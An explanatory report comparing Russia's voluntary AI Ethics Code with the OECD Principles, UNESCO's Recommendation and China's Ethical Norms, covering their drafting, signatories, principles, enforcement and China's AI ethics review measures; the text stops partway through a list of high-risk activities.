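# Russia's Code of Ethics in AI compared with the UNESCO, OECD and Chinese frameworks

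## What are the four documents, and how is Russia connected to each?

Russia's AI Ethics Code (the Code) is a voluntary set of principles and rules of conduct for people and organisations that develop, sell, regulate or use artificial intelligence. AI Alliance Russia, an association of large Russian companies, drew it up with government agencies and opened it for signature in Moscow on 26 October 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had already issued principles on AI in 2019. A Chinese state committee published ethical norms in September 2021, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that November.

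All four texts are soft law, meaning written standards that states or organisations accept without taking on a legal obligation. A government or company that ignores one may still damage its reputation. Governments adopted the OECD and UNESCO texts, while companies and universities signed the Russian one. The Chinese committee published its norms without signatories.

### The OECD Principles and the G20

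The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May 2019. An informal group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD's committee on digital policy used the group's final paper in drafting the Recommendation. The operative text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is about five pages long and contains five principles for everyone involved with AI (the OECD Principles) and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding, labour markets and international co-operation. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more widely on 3 May 2024, largely because of generative AI. OECD recommendations are not legally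 binding, but the organisation regards them as a political commitment and expects adhering states to do their best to follow them.

States outside the OECD may also adhere to its framework, but Russia has not. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) listed the eight non-members that had adhered by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Together with the 38 members and the European Union, they make up the 47 adherents that the OECD (2024) announced in May 2024. Saudi Gazette later reported ten non-member adherents, including Saudi Arabia, and there is no sign that Russia or China has joined them.

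Russia is instead connected to the OECD Principles through the G20, the forum of the largest economies, to which both Russia and China belong. The Japan Times (2019) noted that neither country had signed up to the OECD text when ministers gathered in Japan that June. But the G20 (2019) ministerial statement records that all members attended and committed themselves to an approach guided by the "G20 AI Principles", a non-binding annex drawn from the OECD Recommendation. Later that month, the G20 leaders welcomed the same principles in their Osaka declaration.

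Russia and China endorsed the substance of the OECD Principles through the G20's Osaka declaration, but they have not adhered to the OECD instrument itself. The endorsement covers only the 2019 wording and does not commit Russia to later revisions. For example, the second G20 principle is headed "human-centered values and fairness", while the OECD's current heading, expanded in 2024, names the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

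### The Chinese Norms

The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, a state expert body, wrote China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the Chinese Norms), which appeared on 25 September 2021. The Norms contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, according to the English translation in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The specific requirements cover four kinds of activity: management, research and development, supply, and use. Management includes making policy and supervising the industry, so the Norms are addressed to officials as well as companies, researchers and ordinary users.

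The Norms build on two earlier Chinese documents, the national AI development plan and the governance principles for AI. The Norms contain no penalties and describe no means of enforcement. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies, in its entry *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, classes them as non-binding and lists the Ministry of Science and Technology as a responsible body alongside the committee. Russia has no formal tie to the Norms, which are a domestic Chinese text that no foreign government had a part in adopting.

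### How the Code came about

The Russian Code originated with President Vladimir Putin, who in December 2020 called for an internal ethical code for AI and wanted the profession and business to help write it, according to the state news agency TASS in *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The task went to the AI Alliance, whose members were the search company Yandex, the telecoms operator MTS, the internet company VK, the bank Sber, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund.

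Accounts of the state's role in drafting the Code vary. TASS named the Analytical Center under the Russian government and the Ministry of Economic Development as joint authors with the Alliance. HSE University in Moscow, whose own experts worked on the text, also described the two agencies as co-developers. AI Alliance Russia's announcement of the signing listed them only as supporters, along with the Presidential Administration. On either account, the Code was more than a private industry initiative. Discussions followed at the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament), the Civic Chamber (a consultative body) and Digital Economy (a non-profit organisation). Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said about 500 experts took part in developing the Code. The Alliance's slide deck, *AI Ethics Code*, gives a figure of more than 1,000, but this counts experts with whom the drafters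 discussed the Code, so the two numbers need not conflict.

The signing took place at a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". Chernyshenko attended, as did Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration, and Tatyana Matveeva, who heads the president's department for communications technology. Besides the Alliance's members, the first signatories included the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, the telecoms company Rostelecom, the Kurchatov Institute and several universities. Matveeva said signing would help Russian developers enter foreign markets and win acceptance there.

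The English text of that month, AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, has two sections. The first contains six principles, divided into 23 numbered provisions. The second sets out who counts as an AI actor, how an organisation joins, and what it should do after joining. AI actors are the people and organisations involved in the life cycle of an AI system, including developers, data suppliers, customers and operators, as well as those who write regulations and standards. A signatory appoints an ethics officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the Code. A Commission, whose secretariat the Alliance runs, considers applications and keeps the register of signatories.

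The Code applies only to civilian systems, and only to matters that legislation and technical regulation do not cover, so each new law on AI narrows its scope. Ruslan Ibragimov, a legal scholar at HSE University who took part in the drafting, predicted in 2021 that the Code's provisions would become part of technical standards and law.

### Two English versions

AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, a later English text, keeps the six principles and both sections but differs from the first text in a consistent direction.

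| Subject | Text of October 2021 | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Matters open to the Code | Those that Russian legislation or technical regulation does not cover | Those that national legislation, international rules or technical regulation does not cover |
| AI actors | Persons, "including foreign ones", whose systems operate in Russia or affect people there | Persons and entities in the life cycle, with no territorial limit |
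| Legal basis | Russia's Constitution, AI strategy and National Security Strategy, among others, and treaties that Russia has ratified | "National legislation of the AI Actors" and international treaties |
| National priorities | A factor to take into account, in two provisions | Absent |
| Co-operation between developers | A "national school" of AI development and Russian private investors | An "international school" and private investors in general |

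The Russian original, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, and the first English version both refer to the legislation of the Russian Federation. Someone later removed the references to Russia from the English text, so the changes go well beyond retranslation.

The dates suggest that the wording was changed so that foreign companies could join. The later file's web address is dated 12 May 2023. AI Alliance Russia's *At the Russia-Africa forum, 15 foreign companies joined the Artificial Intelligence Code* (2023), published eleven weeks later, reports what seem to be the first foreign accessions. The 2021 wording would have required a firm in Zambia or Senegal to promise to follow Russian law in all its activities, which it could hardly do. The new wording did not require this.

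The 2021 text already covered foreign companies active in Russia, and the Alliance had presented it from the start as guidance for Russian and foreign developers, so the English rewrite should not be described as opening the Code to foreigners. No known announcement describes an amendment or explains the change. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that Putin called for an update of the Code in late 2023, which was too late to have prompted the rewrite. The English text is most likely an edition for use abroad, though this is inferred from its wording and timing.

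### Who has signed, and who counts

The number of signatories grew slowly at first. The day after the signing, the software association RUSSOFT reported that at least 100 companies were expected to join by the end of the year (*Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics*, 2021). The next round of signing brought the total to about 30. According to the news list on the Code's website, *AI Ethics Code*, the number passed 200 in 2023 and 400 around the middle of 2024.

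Then it doubled in a day. In September 2024 the data-protection news service DataGuidance, in DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), reported that 423 organisations had signed and also that the total stood at 820. Both figures are right. As AI Alliance Russia's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) makes clear, 423 is the number that joined on 18 September 2024, at a technology congress, and 820 is the total afterwards. (The difference, 397, falls slightly short of the "over 400" announced that summer, so the Alliance's own counts do not quite agree.)

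Only ten organisations signed separately that day. The rest evidently joined through two associations, RUSSOFT and a body of AI laboratories, as "associate signatories". Organisations with this status, which was new at the time, declare support for the Code but take no part in the system of ethics officers or the work of the Commission. On these figures, about half of the 820 had accepted the Code only in this weaker sense, so the total overstates their commitment.

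Foreign signatories remain a small minority. The Alliance counted 27, from 20 countries, in September 2024. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) put the number at more than 50 shortly before the forum's signing ceremony in June 2025, where 33 organisations from 22 countries joined. After the ceremony, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) reported over 80 foreign signatories out of more than 900 in total. The Alliance's list of foreign participants, AI Alliance Russia's *Иностранные подписанты* (2025), is numbered up to 84 and includes Kampala International University in Uganda, the Nigerian firm Soft Azure and Laska Technologies of Zambia.

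By April 2026 the Code's website showed 1,294 signatories, without separating full and associate ones. All these numbers ultimately come from the Alliance and the Commission, the bodies that promote the Code and keep its register. DataGuidance took its two figures from a state body, the National Center for Artificial Intelligence Development, and did not do its own count.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

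UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation) in Paris on 23 November 2021, four weeks after the Moscow forum. It is by far the longest of the four documents. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is more than 40 pages long, with a preamble, a part on values and principles, and eleven policy areas, including data, health, gender and the environment. It mainly addresses member states, both as users of AI and as lawmakers, but also offers guidance to companies and other AI actors. States apply it voluntarily, through whatever legislative or other measures their constitutions allow.

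Russia is directly connected to the UNESCO framework as a member of UNESCO. The Alliance's slides credit Russia with "active participation" in the framework's adoption by 193 countries, but this is the Alliance's own description and does not specify what Russian delegates proposed or changed.

An earlier version of the Code's website, *AI Ethics Code*, lists Yuri Lindre as both a member of the Commission and executive secretary of the AI committee in Russia's national commission for UNESCO. By 2026 Lindre was no longer listed as a Commission member but was still in one of its working groups. Russian specialists have remained interested in the Recommendation since its adoption. For example, *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"* (Pankova, 2023) describes a conference on how countries were carrying it out.

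### Did the Code's drafters use the other texts?

Russia's drafters could have drawn on both the OECD and UNESCO texts. The OECD Principles were more than two years old, and Russia had endorsed the G20 version. UNESCO's text was also within reach before its formal adoption. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur* (2021), government representatives met to discuss the draft in April and June 2021, and the version they approved, UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), dates from 25 June, four months before the Code. The Chinese Norms came out only 31 days before the Moscow signing, when the Russian text must have been nearly complete.

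The best evidence that the Code drew on any of the other frameworks concerns UNESCO, and it is weak. Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko said at the signing that the Code's "principles comply with UNESCO recommendations and UN development goals". UNESCO had not yet adopted the Recommendation, so he presumably meant the June draft or UNESCO's work in general. Saying that two texts agree is also a weaker claim than saying that one was a source for the other. In its slides, the Alliance says only that the Code took "all global trends" into consideration.

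The Code's provision on its legal basis names Russian strategies and laws, and treaties that Russia has ratified, but none of the other three documents. *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a survey by the AI centre of MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, covers national strategies and the positions of international organisations. The centre's director sits on the Commission, but the survey appeared in 2022, after the Code had been drafted. The drafters knew of international work on AI ethics and wanted the Code to be seen as consistent with it. Drafts or testimony would be needed to establish whether they took any particular provision from the OECD, UNESCO or China, since similar wording could equally come from vocabulary common to most AI ethics documents of those years.

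## Which principles do the four texts share, and where do they differ?

All four texts cover human-centred development, fairness, transparency, safety, privacy, human oversight and accountability. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a full English translation of the Chinese Norms, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Kaushik, 2021) summarises the Recommendation's values and principles for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

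| Principle | Code (Section I) | Chinese Norms | OECD Principles | Recommendation, after Kaushik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centredness | 1.1 | Art. 3(1) | 1.1, 1.2 | Human rights and freedoms |
| Fairness | 1.4 | Arts. 3(2), 13 | 1.2(a), 1.5(c) | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Transparency | 2.5, 6.1 | Arts. 12, 16 | 1.3 | Transparency and explainability |
| Safety | 2.4, 2.7 | Arts. 12, 15, 17 | 1.4 | Priority for safe and secure systems |
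| Privacy | 2.2, 2.6 | Art. 3(3) | 1.2(a) | Privacy throughout the life cycle |
| Human oversight | 3.1 | Art. 3(4) | 1.2(b), 1.4(b) | As a rule, no life-and-death decisions by AI |
| Accountability | 3.2 | Art. 3(5) | 1.5 | Human liability, audits, impact assessments |

Such overlap is common in AI ethics. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayir, 2026) coded five reports by international bodies, including UNESCO and the OECD, and found transparency, responsibility and trustworthiness in all of them. *Ethical codes of AI development and use* (Savvina, 2025) compared the Code with the Recommendation and two Western texts. It says all four protect human rights, the good of humanity, cultural diversity and non-discrimination. It also says, mistakenly, that the Code does not mention human rights as such. Clause 1.1 makes human rights and freedoms the greatest value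 in AI development, and clause 1.5 encourages AI actors to assess how their systems affect those rights and freedoms.

The strength of the Code's requirements under each principle depends on the verb. AI Alliance Russia's Russian original has three levels. It uses *dolzhny* ("must") for obeying the law and checking for intentional discrimination, the weaker *sleduyet* ("should") for human supervision, and *rekomenduyetsya* ("it is recommended") for telling people that they are dealing with AI. The English versions blur the top two levels by translating *dolzhny* sometimes as "must" and sometimes as "should". Even *dolzhny* creates no legal duty, since signatories only agree to follow the Code's "recommendations".

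### Fairness

Under clause 1.4 of the Code, AI actors must take measures to verify that their algorithms, datasets and processing methods do not entail "intentional discrimination", as AI Alliance Russia's later English text puts it. The clause then recommends, without mentioning intent, tools that detect and prevent discrimination by race, nationality, gender, political views, religion, age, social and economic status, or information about private life.

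The restriction to intent matters because bias in AI is often unintentional. A model trained on a bank's past decisions may rate women lower because loan officers used to do so, even if nobody at the bank wants that result today. The firm duty in clause 1.4 does not cover this case; only the recommendation does.

The clause also contains an exemption. Rules that treat groups of users differently do not count as discrimination if the organisation openly declares them, even if they sort people by the characteristics just listed. For example, an insurer could announce higher prices for young drivers. Read literally, the exemption would also cover a declared rule based on race or religion, because it applies to the whole list. Such a rule might still be illegal, and clause 1.3 obliges AI actors to comply with the law, but the protection would then come from legislation rather than the Code's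 fairness clause.

Neither the Chinese Norms nor the OECD Principles limit fairness to intentional acts or exempt declared segmentation. Article 13 of the Norms calls on developers to avoid "potential data and algorithmic bias", and Article 3(2) adds that providers should offer alternatives to vulnerable groups where necessary. The Norms are broader than the Code on bias but less specific about whom they protect, since they list no protected characteristics. The OECD Principles include "harmful bias" among the risks that AI actors should manage at each phase of a system's life (1.5(c)).

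UNESCO is also concerned with results. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of gender in international AI governance, reports that paragraphs 87 to 90 of the Recommendation oppose AI that perpetuates gender stereotypes or discriminatory biases, or that widens existing gaps such as the pay gap. An AI system can have these effects without anyone intending them. Savvina cites paragraph 28 for the wider aim that AI should not increase inequality and that its benefits should reach all social groups.

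### Values

Clause 1.1 of the Code ranks the individual's rights and freedoms as the greatest value, then lists other values that AI actors should take into account. These include human cognitive and creative abilities, "moral, spiritual and cultural values", cultural and linguistic diversity, and the "traditions and the foundations of nations, peoples, ethnic and social groups". "Foundations" translates *ustoi*, a word for established customs and ways of life. The clause refers to peoples in the plural and does not single out Russian traditions. It has no rule for conflicts between a group's customs and a person's rights, though the ranking suggests that rights should prevail.

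The Chinese Norms have a different order of priority. Article 3(1) combines respect for human rights with "the priority of public interests" and requires compliance with national and regional ethical norms. Its final aim is a "human community with a shared future" in AGORA's translation, or a "community of common destiny for humanity" in CSET's. Both phrases translate a well-known slogan of Chinese foreign policy, so this ethical text for engineers and companies also includes some of the state's diplomatic language.

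The OECD Principles list the rule of law and democratic values alongside human rights (1.2), and they include internationally recognised labour rights. Neither the Code nor the Chinese Norms mentions democracy. The Code's clause 1.3, "Compliance with the law", is narrower than the rule of law because it only obliges AI actors to obey whatever legislation exists, while the rule of law also limits the state. Article 7 of the Chinese Norms comes somewhat closer, since it calls for clear limits on the power of those who manage AI, including officials, and forbids them to misuse that power against people's legal rights.

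Kaushik summarizes UNESCO's values as human rights, the environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. The Recommendation covers gender and the environment in more detail than the other texts do. Member states should encourage women's entrepreneurship and involvement at every stage of an AI system's life, and promote gender diversity in research and industry (paragraphs 88, 91 and 92). *The Gender Code* contrasts this with the OECD and G20 texts, which give gender far less prominence. The OECD Principles mention gender once, among the inequalities that AI should help to reduce. Russia's Code also mentions it once, in clause 1.4, and the Chinese Norms do not mention it.

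The Recommendation says that states and businesses should assess the direct and indirect environmental effects of an AI system throughout its life, which would include a data centre's electricity use. The Code mentions the environment only in clause 2.4, which says that nobody should use AI to harm it on purpose. The Chinese Norms and the OECD Principles fall in between, with general references to sustainability.

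### Prohibited uses

UNESCO says in its recommendation that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and treating them better or worse as a result. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who spoke for the text, said such technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights, according to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. She did not name any country or company.

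The sentence uses "should not", and states apply the Recommendation voluntarily, so "ban" is too strong a word. The newspaper called it a ban, as did VentureBeat's *AI Weekly UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines*. *All that glitters is not gold*, a scholarly review of AI ethics principles, lists "banning social scoring and mass surveillance" among the Recommendation's key points.

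The Code's nearest equivalent is clause 2.4, which rules out any use, including design and testing, of an AI system "capable of purposefully causing harm" to human life, health, property or the environment. In the later English translation, such use "is prohibited", which makes the clause sound more like a law than the Russian original does. The Russian word is *nedopustimo* ("inadmissible"), which AI Alliance Russia's first English version translated as "unacceptable".

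Social scoring and mass surveillance mainly threaten privacy, equality and freedom, which are not on the list in clause 2.4. A scoring system that worked as its owner planned might therefore not breach the clause. Clause 2.3 might apply instead, since it says AI actors should act to prevent or limit "morally unacceptable consequences" that they can reasonably foresee. But it gives no examples, and AI actors have to work out what is unacceptable from the Code's other provisions and mechanisms.

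Clause 2.4 is also difficult to apply to general-purpose software. A language model that can write malicious code could be used in a deliberate attack, even if its developer does not intend this. The clause does not specify whether the harmful purpose must be that of the system, its developer or its user. On the broadest reading, it would rule out a large share of useful systems.

The Chinese Norms contain several prohibitions but mention neither social scoring nor mass surveillance. Article 20 forbids using AI for illegal activities, or in ways that endanger national security, public safety or production safety, or that harm public interests. Article 3(3) forbids the illegal collection of personal information but does not address surveillance that the law allows. The OECD Principles do not list forbidden uses. They rely on safeguards against misuse (1.2(b)) and on risk management (1.5(c)).

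UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation unanimously, as Kaushik notes, and Russia and China were among them. Both governments thus accepted a position on scoring and surveillance that is missing from the texts written in their own countries.

### Human control

The Chinese Norms have the broadest language on human control. Under Article 3(4), humans have full power to make decisions, may choose whether to accept an AI service, may withdraw from an interaction at any time, and may stop an AI system at any time. AGORA translates this last right as a right to "suspend" the system, while CSET uses "terminate", which is a considerably larger power. The article does not specify which humans hold the right. An operator can switch off a company's system, but the drafters are very unlikely to have meant that any customer may do so.

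Clause 3.1 of the Code is more cautious. AI actors should ensure "comprehensive human supervision of any AI system", to an extent that depends on the system's purpose. They might, for example, record important human decisions or keep logs of the system's operation. They should also let a person cancel or prevent the system's socially and legally significant decisions, "where it is reasonably applicable".

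That last phrase drew criticism in August 2022. Ludmila Bogatyreva, head of digital solutions at the agency Polylog, said in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions* that ambiguous wording made the Code's rules hard to understand, and asked what the criteria of reasonable applicability were. Bogatyreva accepted that general guidelines are important, but thought a sound regulatory foundation mattered more because the market needed clearer and more specific rules.

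Bogatyreva's example is slightly inaccurate. In the TASS report, the phrase limits all human supervision, but in the Code it comes at the end of the passage on transparency and cancelling decisions. The criticism still holds, because the duty of supervision is itself limited by the system's purpose, which is equally open to interpretation. A bank and its customer could both read clause 3.1 in good faith and disagree about whether it must be possible to reverse a loan refusal.

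The OECD and UNESCO texts are also vague in places. The OECD's provision on overriding, repairing or shutting down a system that risks causing undue harm applies "as appropriate" (1.4(b)), and its provision on explaining results applies "where feasible and useful" (1.3). Kaushik similarly complains that UNESCO's text calls for states and businesses to take "appropriate measures" to monitor AI systems without guidance on what those are. Such phrases are hard to avoid in documents meant for every industry and, in UNESCO's case, nearly every country. Article 3(4) of the Chinese Norms does avoid them, but the right it sets out is too broad to apply literally.

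The texts are much closer on responsibility. Clause 3.2 of the Code forbids AI actors to hand moral choices or responsibility for consequences to an AI system, and requires that a person or legal entity always answer for what the system does. Article 3(5) of the Chinese Norms makes humans the "ultimate liable subjects". According to Computer Weekly, UNESCO's text also rules out legal personality for AI, so that a company could not shift blame to its software.

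### Provisions with no close match

Clause 2.9 of the Code is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems", which refers to a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly, but the text below the heading is broader. It encourages AI actors to co-operate to identify ways of building universal AI and to prevent the threats such systems may pose. The use of this technology "should be under the control of the state". The Russian original and the first English version call universal AI "strong" AI, while the later English version calls it "general" AI. None of the three versions defines the term, and the clause does not explain what form state control should take.

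The Chinese Norms and the OECD Principles contain nothing comparable to clause 2.9, and Kaushik's summary of the Recommendation mentions nothing like it. Although the Chinese text came from a state committee, it requires human control over all AI and doesn't reserve any type of system for the state. A voluntary code cannot give a government new powers, so clause 2.9 is best read as a statement by industry that it would accept state control.

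The heading of the Code's fifth principle is also unusual: "Interests of AI technologies development outweigh the interests of competition". The clauses under it are milder than this wording, which could suggest that large developers may set competition rules aside. Developers should compare their systems by reliable and uniform methods, to "maintain fair competition" (5.1), keep up their professional skills (5.2), and share data, good practice and warnings about critical vulnerabilities (5.3). None of the clauses permits companies to fix prices or divide up a market.

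Of the four texts, only Russia's Code puts the development of AI ahead of competition, and its corporate authors already hold strong market positions. Article 14 of the Chinese Norms forbids using data and platform monopolies to disrupt orderly competition. The OECD recommends that governments adapt their rules to encourage both innovation and competition (2.3(b)). Like the Code, the OECD favours mechanisms for sharing data (2.2).

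The Code also differs from the other three texts in excluding military systems. Savvina, who faults AI ethics documents for avoiding the subject of war, notes that this exclusion seriously narrows the Code's scope. The Chinese Norms and the OECD Principles neither exclude military AI nor set rules for it. The UNESCO Recommendation aims to stimulate the "peaceful use" of AI, a phrase that Kaushik finds unclear but thinks probably refers to warfare.

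Some provisions of the other texts have no real counterpart in the Code. The OECD's 2024 revision added references to misinformation amplified by AI and to respect for freedom of expression (1.2(a)). Article 17 of the Chinese Norms calls for emergency mechanisms and plans to compensate for losses. UNESCO's principles include protection for whistle-blowers, which would help employees who report that their company ignores its own commitments.

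### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan. The four texts would treat the applicant differently. None gives the applicant a claim in court, although national law may.

| Question | Code | Chinese Norms | OECD Principles | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the bank disclose its use of AI? | Recommended in critical areas of life | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the transparency principle |
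| May the applicant refuse AI? | May ask to end the interaction | Yes | No such right | Not in Kaushik's summary |
| Can the applicant contest the result? | No explicit right | No explicit right | Yes, with information from the bank | Yes, according to Ramos |
| Does the text address unintended bias? | By recommendation only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Clause 2.5 of the Code encourages AI actors to tell users that they are interacting with AI "when it affects human rights and critical areas of people's lives". A loan for a home or medical treatment would probably qualify, though the clause does not define "critical areas". The clause also refers to interaction, under a heading about AI "in communication with a human". An applicant who talks to a chatbot clearly interacts with AI, but if the applicant only fills in a form that a model then scores, the bank could argue that its own staff are the system's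 only users.

The OECD Principles close this gap by providing for "stakeholders" to be made aware of their interactions with AI. The OECD defines stakeholders to include everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly. Under Article 16 of the Chinese Norms, providers should clearly inform users that a product or service contains AI, however important or minor its task, whether it decides on a mortgage or recommends a film.

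The Chinese Norms are strongest on the right to refuse AI. Article 16 calls for simple ways to leave "the AI mode", and Article 19 calls for respecting the right not to use AI at all. A bank that followed them would need another way to handle the application, presumably a human loan officer. Under clause 2.5 of the Code, the applicant can ask to end the interaction, but the clause does not oblige the bank to offer an alternative, so the applicant might be left without a loan.

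The OECD text is the most useful for contesting the bank's refusal, among the three texts whose provisions can be compared line by line. Under it, the bank should provide information that enables people "adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its output" and, where feasible, explain in plain language which factors led to the decision. Clause 3.1 of the Code would let a bank employee reverse the refusal where reasonably applicable, but the applicant has no right to demand this. The Chinese Norms provide for accountability mechanisms (Article 3(5)) and timely responses to user feedback (Article 17), but not for an appeal against a particular decision.

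Ramos, speaking for UNESCO, said that decisions affecting millions of people should be "fair, transparent, and contestable", VentureBeat reported. The aim is clear, but the statement does not establish what procedure a bank would have to offer.

Finally, suppose the refusal resulted from old data in which the bank had lent less to people from the applicant's district, many of whom belong to an ethnic minority. Nobody intended to discriminate. Under the Chinese Norms, the developer should have avoided the bias, and under the OECD Principles, the bank should have looked for it as part of managing risk. UNESCO's principle of non-discrimination also supports addressing such bias. Under Russia's Code, the bank would have met its firm duty once it had verified that no one meant to discriminate. The Code only recommends searching for accidental bias.

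## How is each framework enforced, and what does the state do?

None of the four texts carries a legal penalty. Signatories of the Russian Code largely supervise themselves, and UNESCO and the OECD rely on governments to report their own actions. The Chinese Norms have no enforcement mechanism of their own. China and Russia both adopted binding rules on AI in 2026, but these rules are separate and do not turn the Norms or the Code into law.

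### How the Code works in practice

Each signatory's ethics officer is responsible for the Code day to day and answers questions from outside the organisation. The organisation may set up an internal ethics commission for disputed cases. Companies can have their AI systems certified as complying with the Code, but this is voluntary too.

The clearest incentive to join is clause 2.1 of the Code's second section, which lets anyone granting support to an organisation take into account that it has joined the Code and follows it. A ministry could therefore prefer a signatory when awarding a grant, but it does not have to.

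The Commission had 23 members in April 2026, according to AI Alliance Russia. Its chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. Other members work for Yandex, MTS, the telecoms company Beeline and universities, and one comes from the government's Analytical Center. Most members thus belong to the industry and institutions they supervise, as is usual in self-regulation.

Seven working groups assist the Commission, including groups for medicine, education, justice and journalism. One is responsible for writing compliance criteria and assessing whether signatories meet them. It has six members, including Neznamov, and the register lists almost 1,300 organisations, so the group can hardly examine more than a small fraction of them closely.

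The Commission has mainly produced guidance, including recommendations on self-driving cars, digital services, algorithmic transparency and digital simulations. It also publishes answers to common questions. For example, it considers it desirable to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but opposes a universal requirement because disclosure may be unjustified or the use of AI may already be obvious. The Alliance has presented an ethics code for AI in medicine and a white paper on AI ethics.

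Anyone who comes across an unethical use of AI can report it through a form on the Code's website. The Commission promises to review the message and reply. The site describes no penalty and no procedure for expelling a signatory, and no complaint is known to have led to either. The lack of known cases could mean that signatories behave well, few people complain, or the Commission settles complaints privately, but the public record does not show which.

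The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank and the regulator of its banks and insurers, published its own ethics code for AI in finance in July 2025. That code is also advisory, but a bank has more reason to listen to the body that licenses it than to an industry commission, so the central bank's recommendations may have more effect in finance than the Code's.

### Reporting to UNESCO and the OECD

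UNESCO expects its member states to report periodically on how they apply the Recommendation, but it cannot punish a state that reports late or does little. It offers two tools, both of which the Recommendation called for.

The Readiness Assessment Methodology is a questionnaire about a country's law, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. A government completes it with UNESCO's support, and the result is a report on gaps and priorities. The ethical impact assessment covers a single AI system. A project team, or a public body buying software, answers questions about who the system might harm and what could prevent this.

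Russia has the same reporting responsibilities as other UNESCO members, but it is unclear whether its government has completed a readiness assessment. Even a completed assessment would describe the country's laws and institutions, not test whether Sberbank or Yandex follows UNESCO's principles.

The OECD also monitors governments' policies. Its digital policy committee reports to the Council on how adherents carry out the OECD Principles, as it did in 2024, five years after their adoption. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies is a reference tool that also covers non-adherents such as China.

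Russia has not adhered to the OECD instrument, so it has made no commitment under it that the Council could review. The OECD also suspended Russia's participation in its bodies in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, which closed Russia's most obvious route into the organisation's AI policy discussions. Russia did endorse the G20 version of the principles, but that version has no comparable review.

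### China's ethics review

Since the Norms appeared, Chinese ministries have made ethics review compulsory for much of the country's AI research. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies first issued trial measures for all the sciences in September 2023. These cover research on people and animals, as well as other work that could endanger health, the environment or public order. Article 4 requires organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive fields.

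Ten government departments, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, then issued measures specifically for AI. The measures are dated 20 March 2026, and the ministry announced them on 3 April. An English report from the state news agency Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), called them a "trial guideline", which makes them sound more optional than they are. They took effect on the day of issue, set deadlines and provide for punishment.

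They apply to research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Their opening article cites the law on scientific and technological progress, the 2023 measures and other rules as its basis, but does not name the Norms. The two texts still share many terms, including fairness, privacy and controllability.

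Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which contains an unofficial translation, describes ethics committees as compulsory for every company that develops AI. This goes too far. Article 9 refers back to the 2023 rule about sensitive fields, and Article 12 provides for organisations without a committee, which can hire an outside service centre. What they cannot do is skip the review, which the industry ministry's official explanation breaks down into stages:

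1. The project leader applies to the organisation's committee or to a service centre. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users, and includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written promise to follow ethical rules.
2. The committee or centre decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. An ordinary review meeting needs at least five members, while two can handle a project with no more than everyday risks. In a public emergency, the review should normally take no more than 72 hours.
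3. Within 30 days of accepting the application, the reviewers approve the project, send it back for revision and another review, or reject it. They can extend the deadline in complicated cases.
4. For work on a government list of high-risk activities, outside experts re-examine the first opinion before the final decision. They have 30 days to respond.
5. An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal. The appeal goes to the same committee or centre, which must decide again within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient.
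6. The reviewers return to an approved project at least once a year as a rule, or every six months if it is on the high-risk list. They can suspend or end it.

Geopolitechs translates the middle outcome in the third stage as "approval after modification". The Chinese wording means that the reviewers look at the project again after the changes, so a developer who has made the requested changes does not yet have permission.

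Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, traceability and privacy. They ask, for example, how the developer selected training data, whether logs make it possible to trace a decision, and whether users can intervene in the system's basic operation. They also look for safeguards against "algorithmic exploitation", a concern Geopolitechs connects with ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms, whose software manages drivers and couriers.

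The high-risk list has three entries:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
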